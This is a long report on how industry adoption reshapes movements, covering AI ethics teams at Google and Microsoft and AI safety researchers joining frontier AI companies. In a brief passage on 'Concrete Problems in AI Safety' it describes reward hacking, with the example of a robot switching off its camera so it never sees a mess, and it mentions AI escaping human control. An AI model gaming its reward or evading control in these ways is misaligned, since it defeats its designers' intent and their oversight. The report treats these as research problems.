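"Dual-use design" means redefining a proposal so that it also serves people with a different purpose. A town that cares little about the climate may still want a small local grid with solar panels and batteries to keep its hospital powered after a hurricane.

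All three strategies help a movement get its technology adopted, but each can affect how much of its programme the movement keeps. The term "open source" is an example of judo. A group of programmers adopted it in 1998 because they thought "free software" put businesses off, and they promoted shared code as a better way to engineer programs. This worked extremely well. Stallman refused to use the term, complaining that it left out freedom. A company that had accepted only the engineering argument had no reason to object to a recorder that stopped its owner from running modified software.

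Recycling ran into a similar problem. A city that recycles to save money has a reason to stop when recycling no longer saves money. In 2018 China stopped taking most foreign waste paper and plastic, prices for these materials fell sharply, and some American towns ended kerbside recycling.

### What seems to protect a programme

The cases in this report are useful for seeing how particular protections work and where they fail. Like the three cases in Hess's 2005 article, they can't show how often industries absorb movements. Gamson's random sample comes closest to giving a frequency, but it covers a different kind of challenger.

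There is fairly good evidence that who controls the standard affects how much of its programme a movement keeps. The two fair trade certifiers started with similar rules, and the one where producers had votes kept coffee plantations out. But this compares only two organisations, which also had different leaders and markets. It also shows that control protects the priorities of whoever holds it. The small producers defended their own interests, and hired pickers were no better represented than farmworkers were when California's organic growers wrote their rules.

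Legal protection has the clearest mechanism. Anyone can read the GPL and see what a company would have to do to get round it, and some of the best evidence comes from companies that tried to restrict open software they owned. In 2023 HashiCorp put a restrictive licence on new versions of Terraform, a popular tool for managing cloud computers. It could not withdraw the versions it had already released, so users took the last open one and continued it as a separate project, OpenTofu. When the company behind Redis, a widely used database, did much the same in 2024, Amazon and Google helped to support a breakaway version, and a year later the company offered an open licence again. Having such rich allies clearly helped. The main limitation is that a law or licence can protect only what somebody can write down and check, such as a forbidden pesticide or a duty to publish code, so it probably could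 not have protected the recycling movement's aim of strengthening communities.

The evidence that independent money matters is weaker. The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity, paid for a Linux developer's lawsuit against the software company VMware in 2015. Later that year it appealed to individual donors, saying it was difficult to rely on corporate funding while enforcing the GPL. The suit failed in the German courts, but VMware said it would remove the disputed code. Equal Exchange could afford to leave TransFair because its income came from its own customers. But both organisations survived, and nobody has counted those that may have refused industry money and closed. The volunteer recycling centres were also independent of the waste companies, yet many closed once cities started paying for collection.

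Pressure from outside helped in all three movements. Starbucks acted just before a protest, opponents of incinerators gave an opening to recyclers who were talking to industry, and Stallman's foundation kept writing stricter licences after others had settled their differences with business. It is less clear whether disruption generally works. Gamson found that groups using violence or other disruptive tactics succeeded more often, but *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998) reports that later studies disagree. For example, violent strikes did worse than peaceful ones in Italy but better in France.

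An outside wing also carries a risk, because internal splits were associated with failure in Gamson's data, and several of the reanalyses confirmed this. To outsiders, a movement with one group negotiating and another protesting looks much like a movement that has split. The American fair trade companies that left TransFair may have been both an outside wing and a split. They kept a stricter version of fair trade alive, but their departure left the certifier with fewer members who would object to plantations.

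## What happened when technology companies took up AI ethics?

Some of the companies that now employ AI safety researchers had earlier taken up AI ethics research, which deals with discrimination, lack of accountability and other social harms of AI systems in use. The field grew partly out of complaints that companies and public agencies were letting software make decisions about people without checking whether it treated them fairly.

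In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that a program American courts used to predict reoffending had wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Two years later the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong about dark-skinned women up to 35% of the time but hardly ever about white men, according to *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, an account of Gebru's later career in the technology newsletter Platformer.

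Outsiders could repeat this test, and companies could fix the errors it found. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji ran it again later in 2018, the three companies from the first study had cut their errors sharply. Amazon's software, which the first study hadn't covered, misclassified about 31% of dark-skinned women. But better accuracy didn't address the concerns of campaigners who wanted police to stop using facial analysis altogether, and who thought software that worked equally well on everyone could be more dangerous.

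Researchers now had enough work to share that they needed their own conferences, and two began in 2018. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) counted 1,775 papers in the two conferences' proceedings by July 2025.

Companies answered their critics partly by publishing principles. Google published its principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. They included promises to avoid unfair bias and not to build weapons. Google, Facebook and Microsoft also set up ethics teams, and companies sponsored the conferences where the researchers published. One conference, ACM FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), took the precaution of allowing sponsors to give only to a general fund. Its *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support* also promises to disclose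 what sponsors get in return.

### Google's Ethical AI team

Gebru joined Google and led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Other researchers envied the team for work that often challenged mainstream practice, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). In 2020 Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington and several colleagues wrote a paper about the risks of large language models, which Google was already using in its search engine.

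"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned that training large language models used a great deal of energy, that nobody could properly check or document the enormous amount of text they learned from, and that people might mistake fluent output for understanding. It also criticized what is known as undone science, though it didn't use the term, arguing that fewer researchers worked on systems that needed less data and energy because companies could make money from bigger models.

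In an email to colleagues, which Platformer published, Gebru said she had told Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. In November, she wrote, a senior manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and ordered her to retract it. Nobody would tell her who had objected. Her manager could only read her the criticisms from a confidential document, and Google ignored her written reply.

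Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave staff a different account. He said Google required two weeks to review a paper and had received this one a day before the deadline. The reviewers then found that it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru threatened to leave unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone it had consulted, and Google accepted her resignation. Gebru replied that she had only asked to discuss a leaving date after her holiday, and that Google had fired her.

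Dean's complaint about energy was partly justified. The draft cited an estimate that one elaborate training procedure had emitted as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes. Dean and other Google engineers calculated in 2021 that the estimate was about 88 times too high. But a reviewer who finds a doubtful figure normally asks for a correction. The draft already had 128 references, and another Google researcher, Nicolas Le Roux, said the company had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review.

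It is hard to tell from outside whether Gebru resigned. But the two accounts agree on the most important point, that Google could order its own ethics researchers to withdraw a paper about its main line of business without telling them who had objected. The paper still came out at FAccT in March 2021, because Bender was a tenured professor and didn't need Google's permission.

By then Google had dismissed Mitchell as well. Mitchell had used software to search company emails for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Google said she had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its network. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) reports that Mitchell's union was concerned the company was retaliating. The security violation and the retaliation could both be real, since an employer can enforce a legitimate rule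 more eagerly against a critic. On the day of the dismissal Google also finished its inquiry into Gebru's departure. It didn't publish the findings but did tie executives' pay to diversity goals, according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021).

More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter protesting Google's treatment of Gebru. Times Higher Education reported that FAccT had suspended Google as a sponsor, but a conference organiser told Inside Higher Ed that Google's researchers could still attend and present their work. Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021), three groups that support under-represented researchers, condemned the dismissals and questioned whether they should keep taking Google's money.

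Selznick's account of the Tennessee Valley Authority fits this outcome fairly well. Google needed ethics researchers for its reputation, but it could build and sell language models without them, so the researchers had little bargaining power. Gebru had reached a similar conclusion in her email, which advised colleagues to stop writing internal documents and look for ways to apply pressure from outside. In December 2021 she founded an independent research institute with money from charitable foundations.

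### Cuts at other companies

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. They helped product designers apply the company's principles, and invented a role-playing game in which designers imagined how a product might do harm. In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes a recording in which a vice-president, John Montgomery, told the team that senior executives wanted OpenAI's latest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". Montgomery said the team wasn't going away, but Microsoft closed it in March 2023.

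Before that, the team had studied Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. They warned that it could copy living artists' styles almost perfectly and suggested blocking artists' names from requests. Employees said that Microsoft launched the tool in several countries without blocking the names. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the team's concerns.

Other companies made similar cuts. Meta disbanded a Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people in 2022 (Fortune, 2022) and broke up another team a year later, according to TweakTown's *Meta dissolves its team focussing on responsible AI development*. OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in July 2026 after less than a year, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026). She had earlier worked on Meta's responsible-AI team.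 *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了* (波波夫, 2026), an article from the research institute of the Chinese company Tencent, reports that OpenAI then said it would no longer have a single ethics chief.

Google kept its AI responsibility team but moved it out of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that about 90 people were to join the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared the team would become less independent and less able to spot dangers in new models.

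The companies usually reply that they are spreading the work across product teams. Microsoft told Fortune (2023) that it still had "hundreds" of people working on AI ethics, many of them alongside engineers. This arrangement is reasonable, because a central team can easily write principles that no engineer knows how to apply. But an ethics specialist in a product team may report to the manager whose launch they would delay by raising concerns.

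Critics often call all this "ethics washing", or adopting the language of ethics for show. Frimpong (2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, using public documents, and distinguishes washing from "ethics suppression", in which ethical oversight formally exists but has lost its influence over decisions. The distinction is useful because the two require different evidence. A critic can show washing by comparing a company's public statements with its actions, but showing suppression requires finding out what happened to the ethics team's objections, which usually only employees know. By the employees' account, Microsoft's team did real work and executives overruled it, which is closer to suppression.

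### What practitioners report

Work on AI ethics doesn't necessarily end when a company closes the team responsible for it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who do or manage this work in companies. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, but the review includes many findings that are unflattering to companies.

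In the early studies, testing a product for bias usually depended on one determined employee, who might raise the matter informally. Since 2023, many practitioners have described regular procedures for this testing, and some companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. Free software for measuring bias, which few practitioners had heard of before 2022, is now in common use.

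Most of this evidence comes from interviews, which 106 of the studies used. Only two ran controlled experiments. The earlier and later studies generally questioned different people at different companies, and companies that take the work seriously may be more willing to let researchers in. One study avoids part of this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought people in their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

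Practitioners' main complaint is still that companies give ethics work a lower priority than building and launching products, as more than 120 of the studies report. Ethics staff often have to work within a product team's deadline and budget, which leaves time for only a superficial test. Start-ups have even less time and money to spare for this work.

Lack of expertise is about as common a complaint. Some practitioners tried to prevent a model from discriminating on the basis of sex by deleting the column that recorded it, although a model can often infer sex from other information. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. More than 100 studies also found official guidance too general to help with a particular product.

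Practitioners said they could win over managers by making ethics work quicker, or by arguing that it would protect the company's reputation and long-term profits. Explaining how a model reached its decisions became easier to justify once customers asked for it. Legal risk was a particularly powerful argument, and it could work before a law took effect, because companies wanted to be ready.

These arguments resemble what Hess calls ideological judo, and they have the same weakness. A manager who supports bias testing because it helps sales has no reason to support it when it doesn't. Practitioners told researchers that appeals to profit tended to produce superficial compliance. The law is a firmer basis, but Deng and colleagues warn that companies can satisfy it with paperwork. They cite Lauren Edelman's research on American discrimination law, which found that courts accepted employers' new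 human-resources procedures as evidence of good faith, even where little else had changed.

Most of the 161 studies concern older kinds of AI, such as programs that score loan applications. Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier AI companies, where they suspect conditions may differ.

### How OpenAI talks about ethics

With so little research from inside those companies, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, studied what OpenAI has published. They collected 424 articles from its website, from December 2015 to July 2025, and 30 research publications that used the word "ethics" or a variant of it. They counted terms belonging to 75 concepts, used software to group related phrases, and read the passages that mentioned ethics.

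Only 16 of the 424 web articles used the word "ethics". The one that used it most announced the hiring of a compliance officer whose previous job title included the word. In 2024 alone, OpenAI's articles used "safe" or "safety" 687 times and "risk" 386 times. OpenAI had filed 52 articles under "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them mentioned ethics in the text.

The word was more common in OpenAI's research, where it appeared in 31 of the 180 publications the researchers checked. Two of the three publications that used it most had co-authors from outside the company.

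Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a narrower vocabulary of safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and that this is a form of ethics washing. Their counts support the first point better than the second. OpenAI hardly ever mentions ethics, so it isn't using the word as cover. It did not give up the word either, since the articles used it more in 2024 than in any earlier year, but talk of safety grew much faster.

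The study's word counts also can't measure how much work OpenAI does on bias, only which words it prefers. The researchers found a burst in the use of "policy" in 2017 and 2018, but OpenAI was mostly using it as a technical term for the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions. Similarly, an article could discuss discrimination at length under the heading of safety.

The choice of word matters more because the two fields mostly don't overlap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 on AI safety and found that ethics papers had long dealt with injustice and harm that people already experience, whereas safety papers mostly tried to anticipate dangers from more capable systems. A language model sorted the papers by how they treated the other field and classed 95.4% as not engaging with it. That figure exaggerates the hostility between the fields, because a specialised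 paper on biased lending has little reason to discuss runaway AI. But it does suggest that a company can hire many safety researchers without gaining much expertise in discrimination.

### Tools without their makers

Companies have held on to the methods of AI ethics more firmly than to the researchers who worked on it. In 2019, Mitchell, Gebru and other researchers proposed "model cards", short documents that state what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. Google still publishes model cards, years after both women left, and frontier AI companies publish longer versions called system cards. Companies also still use bias tests and internal audits after closing the teams that promoted them.

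Companies narrowed the question when they adopted these methods. Bias tests help a company improve a product it has already decided to build, whereas "Stochastic Parrots" asked whether it should build such large models at all. The methods can also become a formality, and some practitioners worry that this is happening to documentation.

The companies still make most of the decisions, including which principles to keep. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. Legal duties are harder to drop, but some are easy to avoid. Since July 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and to publish the results, but employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their software. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits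 from only 18.

Much of what the ethics researchers asked for remains undone. Companies still train large language models on text that no one has fully documented and that outsiders can rarely inspect. The people an AI system affects have little say in its design. Deng and colleagues found that companies now consult users more often, but mostly to find faults after the product's main features are settled. Workers who label data for AI systems often lack the training to spot unfairness in it, and they have few ways to tell the company when they do notice a problem.

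## How did AI safety researchers come to work for the companies that build AI?

People who shared AI safety researchers' worries helped to start DeepMind (now part of Google), OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies. Google and Microsoft, by contrast, had existed for decades when they hired AI ethics researchers.

### A small field and its donors

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He at first hoped to build a superhuman AI quickly, then decided it would probably destroy humanity unless someone worked out how to give it the right goals. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which uses up everything else on Earth to make them. Few academics took these ideas seriously. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*,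 the Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra compares their attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone who wants to recruit them to a religion.

The worry became easier to study in 2016, when six researchers published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits this paper with turning a philosophical concern into a technical agenda. One of its five problems is "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot might switch off its camera so that it never sees a mess. Another problem is how to supervise a system when people can't check everything it does. An engineer could run experiments on either problem without believing that AI might end the world. Four of the six researchers worked at Google or OpenAI, so companies helped shape the agenda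 from early on.

Whether this was a social movement depends on how one defines the term. It had few members, and they hardly ever protested. Nevertheless, *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) describes sustained campaigning by AI researchers, who wrote open letters, set up research centres and advised governments. Several thousand of them signed a set of principles drawn up at a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California.

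Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, prefer the term "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They studied the community's web forums, career advice, research papers, prize competitions and forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their findings that close networks and a common jargon gave a fairly small group a lot of influence over policy, but also a tendency to think alike. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adds that the community's funders overlap and that it grew mainly outside universities.

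Much of the money for AI safety came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Its largest funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Transformer, a newsletter that Coefficient Giving also funds, reports that the organisation had given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024. Another effective altruist group, the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, recommended jobs at the AI companies, so the companies could recruit researchers with the movement's encouragement.

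### Founders who feared their own product

DeepMind began in London in 2010. One of its founders, Shane Legg, had written a doctoral thesis on superhuman machine intelligence, which he considered a grave danger. Legg and a co-founder, Demis Hassabis, met their first big investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board.

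Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller that year and, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who had both warned in public that AI could threaten humanity, launched OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. Musk in particular didn't trust Google with the technology. In 2017 Open Philanthropy pledged OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board.

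All seven of Anthropic's co-founders left OpenAI in 2020, according to the journalist Stephanie Palazzolo. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) attributes the split to disagreement about OpenAI's approach to safety. Dario Amodei, the lead author of "Concrete Problems", became Anthropic's chief executive. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime donor to safety research, led Anthropic's first round of investment. Several of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers left in 2024. Jan Leike went to Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever co-founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence.

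Starting with OpenAI, people who distrusted the leading AI companies repeatedly founded new ones. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher, has said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect something was going wrong.

Organic farming had nothing quite like this. Danone had sold dairy products for decades before it bought organic brands, and its managers were a different group from the farmers who founded CCOF. The movements Hess studied also included small firms, but larger companies often bought the successful ones. A larger company also bought DeepMind, but OpenAI and Anthropic grew into incumbents themselves, so part of the movement became the industry that the rest was trying to influence.

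The two parts still mix socially. Transformer describes a San Francisco Bay Area in which almost every safety researcher has close friends, colleagues and lovers working either in the same office or at a frontier AI company. A founder and several researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests the companies' models, used to work for those companies. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined the company in 2025. These ties help information travel quickly in a small field, but they also make it harder for an outsider to tell an independent judgement from a favour to a friend, even when everyone is acting in good faith.

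### How many work inside the companies?

Despite this history, the available counts suggest that most AI safety researchers do not work for frontier AI companies, though none of the counts is very good.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. It estimates that only 15% of the technical researchers worked at four large AI companies, with 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta.

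The analyst listed every organisation he could find, checked its staff page, publications and LinkedIn, and then made what he called an intuitive guess at how many people there worked on safety. This method works well enough for a charity whose website shows all ten employees, but badly for a company with thousands of employees and no public list of who does what. One reader replied that DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. The analyst accepted that the company figures might be too low, and that they left out employees who work on safety only some of the time.

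A newer estimate puts many more safety staff at the companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated the number of people in safety roles and concluded that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, gives the total as about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It puts OpenAI's safety staff at around 200 and xAI's at two or three.

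OpenAI can't have gone from 15 safety researchers to 200 in a few months, so the two counts must measure different things. Mentat points out that it isn't clear which jobs Olson included. A researcher who studies whether models deceive people and a moderator who deals with abusive users could both have "safety" in their job titles. On these figures, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have about 170 safety staff between them. Palazzolo reports that Anthropic had around 3,000 employees in May 2026, so even at a company founded over safety concerns, the great majority seem to do other work.

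If Olson's 373 are added to the roughly 1,000 people the 2025 analysis found outside the companies, the companies would account for a little over a quarter of the field. Ryan Kidd, who runs the training programme MATS, estimates that the whole field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers, which would reduce the companies' share to between a tenth and a fifth. But he mentioned this range in passing and gave no method, and a broader definition of the field would probably also add people inside the companies.

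Frontier AI companies probably employ a large minority of AI safety researchers, but surveys don't establish the exact share. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and found that 71% worked in universities. They recruited mainly through one academic-style conference, and company researchers may be less likely to attend it or to answer questions about their work, so the survey may undercount them.

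### Pay, computing power and access

Headcounts understate the companies' importance, because their researchers have far more resources. They are also much better paid. The average stipend for a doctoral student in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. Students are a poor comparison for experienced engineers, but non-profits also pay much less. In a 2025 online discussion, one participant said Anthropic offered mid-level engineers and researchers around $550,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's charity reported paying its fifth-highest earner about $184,000 in 2023, although the filing omits staff it employed through a separate company.

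Less than a decade ago, a university laboratory could train a language model on a handful of specialised chips. By 2025, training a leading model took more than 100,000 of them and hundreds of millions of dollars. Most safety experiments need far less, since they study existing models. Outsiders have more trouble getting full access to those models. Anyone can pay to send questions to a commercial model, but usually only its developer can examine its internal workings or test it before release.

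David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers feel they have to join a company to study the most advanced models. That may be partly a misperception. Some company employees told Transformer they had little more access than academics.

Companies and non-profits recruit from the same training programmes. Applications to MATS, which pairs beginners with experienced researchers for a few months, rose about twentyfold in three years. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* lists mentors from Anthropic, DeepMind and independent groups, and several alumni have started their own organisations. The companies therefore help train new researchers as well as hiring existing ones, which gives them some say in which problems beginners learn to find interesting.

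### One researcher's reasons for joining

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote reports on whether advanced AI might seek power over people. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic. According to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*, he now works on Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants its AI model to behave.

The essay Carlsmith published about the move is a useful statement of the case for joining because it doesn't play down the danger. He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's future. He believes none of them has an adequate plan to prevent this, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any of them build superintelligence with today's knowledge.

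One of his reasons for going anyway was to learn from the people who would have to make advanced AI safe in practice. He had spent years writing about how to do this, mostly in abstract terms, and wanted to know what he was missing.

Carlsmith also expects to have influence. A company with a leading model can test it for alarming behaviour and publish the results, show its rivals that a precaution is affordable, or support regulation without seeming opposed to the technology. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do such things, but he is wary of arguments that depend on the company doing them at a crippling cost to its business. This qualification is important because the decisions that matter most for safety may well be expensive.

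Both reasons depend on the belief that somebody will build the technology regardless. Carlsmith considers this the only respectable justification for trying to build superintelligence. He prefers today's world to one without Anthropic, but adds in a footnote that a fair comparison would have to include whatever Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. If they had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more careful or just faster, and nobody can test which.

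Carlsmith doesn't think his decision depends on that comparison, because a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall. The usual reply is that an employee mostly strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing. Carlsmith's argument is therefore strongest for people whose own work could change what the company builds, and much weaker for someone who runs its payroll.

### Lending a good name

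When a respected researcher joins a company, the company looks more trustworthy. This is worth money because a reputation for safety attracts other talented people. Lazzaro (2024) reported that growing distrust of OpenAI's leadership might be helping Anthropic recruit.

Carlsmith accepts that his move might lead people to trust Anthropic more than they should, so he has said publicly what he does and doesn't endorse. He feels better about Anthropic than about some of its competitors, but he worries more about AI escaping human control than he thinks most of its staff do, and he might have pushed harder for regulation than the company has. These reservations only help people who read his very long essay. A legislator who knows only that another prominent person worried about AI has joined Anthropic will see the move as an endorsement without them.

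Remmelt Ellen, a longstanding critic of the AI companies, makes a related complaint about the safety community as a whole. Ellen argues that it backed Anthropic because the founders promised to put safety first, and kept recommending jobs there as the company turned to selling models to Amazon and the military. In Ellen's view, supporters never checked whether the original reason for the company still held.

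To do that, they would need to know what would count as failure. Carlsmith says that Anthropic should perhaps drop out of the race one day, and that he wishes he were more confident it would. Readers asked him what would justify dropping out. Karnofsky, speaking for himself, has said in answer to a similar question that he can't name a level of capability at which he would stop. He would stop if a model were both powerful enough to do unlimited harm and visibly hostile. In less clear cases, he would ask whether stopping would persuade governments and other companies to act, or whether they would laugh and carry on. That is a reasonable way to decide, but it gives outsiders almost no commitment to hold the company to.

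### Making AI arrive sooner

Some of the best-known work by safety-minded researchers also made AI more powerful. At OpenAI, Jared Kaplan and others worked out "scaling laws", which predict how much a language model will improve as its size, training data and computing power increase. Dario Amodei's teams used this approach to train larger and larger models. *Pathways to AGI* notes that the same work became the foundation of Anthropic's strategy after Kaplan co-founded the company, so the split left two companies pursuing the same approach.

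*Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed 17 people in the field, several of whom thought the movement had made a mistake by supporting the leading companies and so encouraging a race between them. Adam Gleave, who runs the research non-profit FAR.AI, said that the AI safety community "quite possibly has been harmful for the world". The interviewees disagreed widely about what the movement's mistakes were, and 17 people are too few to represent the field, but they included employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as outside critics.

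Defenders reply that other people would soon have found the scaling laws, and that safety researchers need to study powerful models. Carlsmith adds that parts of the community have been too wary of safety work that might also make AI more capable, though he sees arguments on both sides. He thinks the good Anthropic can do outweighs the harm of adding to the race, but he is less sure of this than he would like to be.

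The belief that somebody will build the technology anyway can be partly self-fulfilling, because each company that acts on it gives the others one more competitor to fear. Carlsmith considers whether Anthropic should behave as it would want every company to behave, and stay out. He rejects this because some of the other companies have made it fairly clear that they would go ahead whatever anyone else did. If he is right, one company's restraint would achieve little by itself, but it would still matter whether enough companies and governments could agree to restrain the rest.

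Researchers also have to consider where their talent is most useful. Carlsmith concedes that Anthropic already employs a worrying share of the field's talent, and that this could make its researchers think alike and leave others reluctant to criticise the company. He decided that his job was worth taking even though it would add to the problem. Many of his colleagues could probably say the same of their jobs, and the concentration is the result of these individual decisions.

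### Being free to object

Before he accepted the job, Carlsmith negotiated what he would be allowed to write. Anthropic has to approve anything he writes about his work there, but he may write freely about other subjects, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he isn't speaking for the company. Other researchers have worked under much tighter terms. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that people avoided projects they didn't expect the company to let them publish.

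Carlsmith lists several pressures that remain despite formal permission, including confidential information, lack of time and the wish to get on with colleagues. He says he will leave if he finds he can't write what he wants to.

Carlsmith's readers pressed him hardest about money. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, so an employee who persuades the company to delay a dangerous model could lose a great deal of money. One reader thought that anyone who helps judge a model's safety should take no shares. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real but decided to accept the shares for the time being, partly to give money away and partly for his own and his family's security.

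An Anthropic employee said they rarely thought about the value of the shares when they argued for something costly. Another participant replied that people often don't notice what influences them, which is surely right. Others thought that working all day among people who believe in the company would bias someone's judgement more than shares would. That may also be true, but it is hardly a reason to add a financial incentive.

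The shares also affect people who never joined the companies. Anthropic has offered to match its staff's donations of shares to charity, at three to one for some early employees, and much of that money could go to AI safety. Independent groups might then be able to pay better salaries and rely less on a single large donor, but their income would depend on the success of a company they are supposed to watch.

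### The people outside the building

PauseAI, a protest group, wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Holly Elmore, who founded its American branch, was one of the 17 people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*. Elmore condemned the hope of making AI safe through "elite shady back-room deals", meaning the strategy of getting trusted people into powerful jobs at AI companies so that they could influence the values of the first superhuman system. Even if the strategy worked, the public would have no say in those values.

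One reader of the interviews objected that the same strategy sounds much less sinister when described as building a culture of safety at the companies that matter. Both descriptions seem accurate. The reader also thought the field's early members were right to stick to technical work, because they were bad at politics and would probably have done damage if they had tried it.

Carlsmith supports an international halt to the development of superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. He gives two reasons for staying at an AI company rather than leaving to campaign for a halt. First, a pause is useful mainly because it gives researchers time to work on safety, so someone has to do that work. Second, AI companies are well placed to help bring about a pause, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger or supporting regulation. Some employees have objected in public without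 making the larger sacrifice of resigning. Several at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

Transformer reports that the commentator Anton Leicht doubts a mass movement would help. People turn out over jobs, children and data centres, and Leicht fears that a coalition built on those concerns would stop campaigning on the risk of human extinction as soon as that issue became inconvenient. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that legislators will deal with AI in any case, and will listen to whoever has organised.

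So far PauseAI and its allies have much less to bargain with than Starbucks' critics did. In March 2026 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand that the chief executives of AI companies commit to pausing if everyone else does. Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Elmore spoke, as did Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, which for most of its history had regarded persuading the public as a distraction.

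## Which safety research do AI companies take up, and how does it change?

An AI company can offer safety researchers high pay and access to its best models, but it has more reason to support some projects than others. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted the papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large preprint archive, found 80, and sorted each into the best-fitting category.

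| Research area | Aim | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgments of their answers | 31 |
| Interpretability | Read a model's internal workings | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep a model reliable in unusual situations and under attack | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce any tendency to gather power | 3 |
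| Honesty | Get models to report accurately what they have learned | 3 |
| Safety by design | Find kinds of AI that are safer from the start | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms | Build deliberately flawed models to study, as biologists study mice | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting with one another | 0 |
| Control | Limit the damage a model with the wrong goals could do | 0 |

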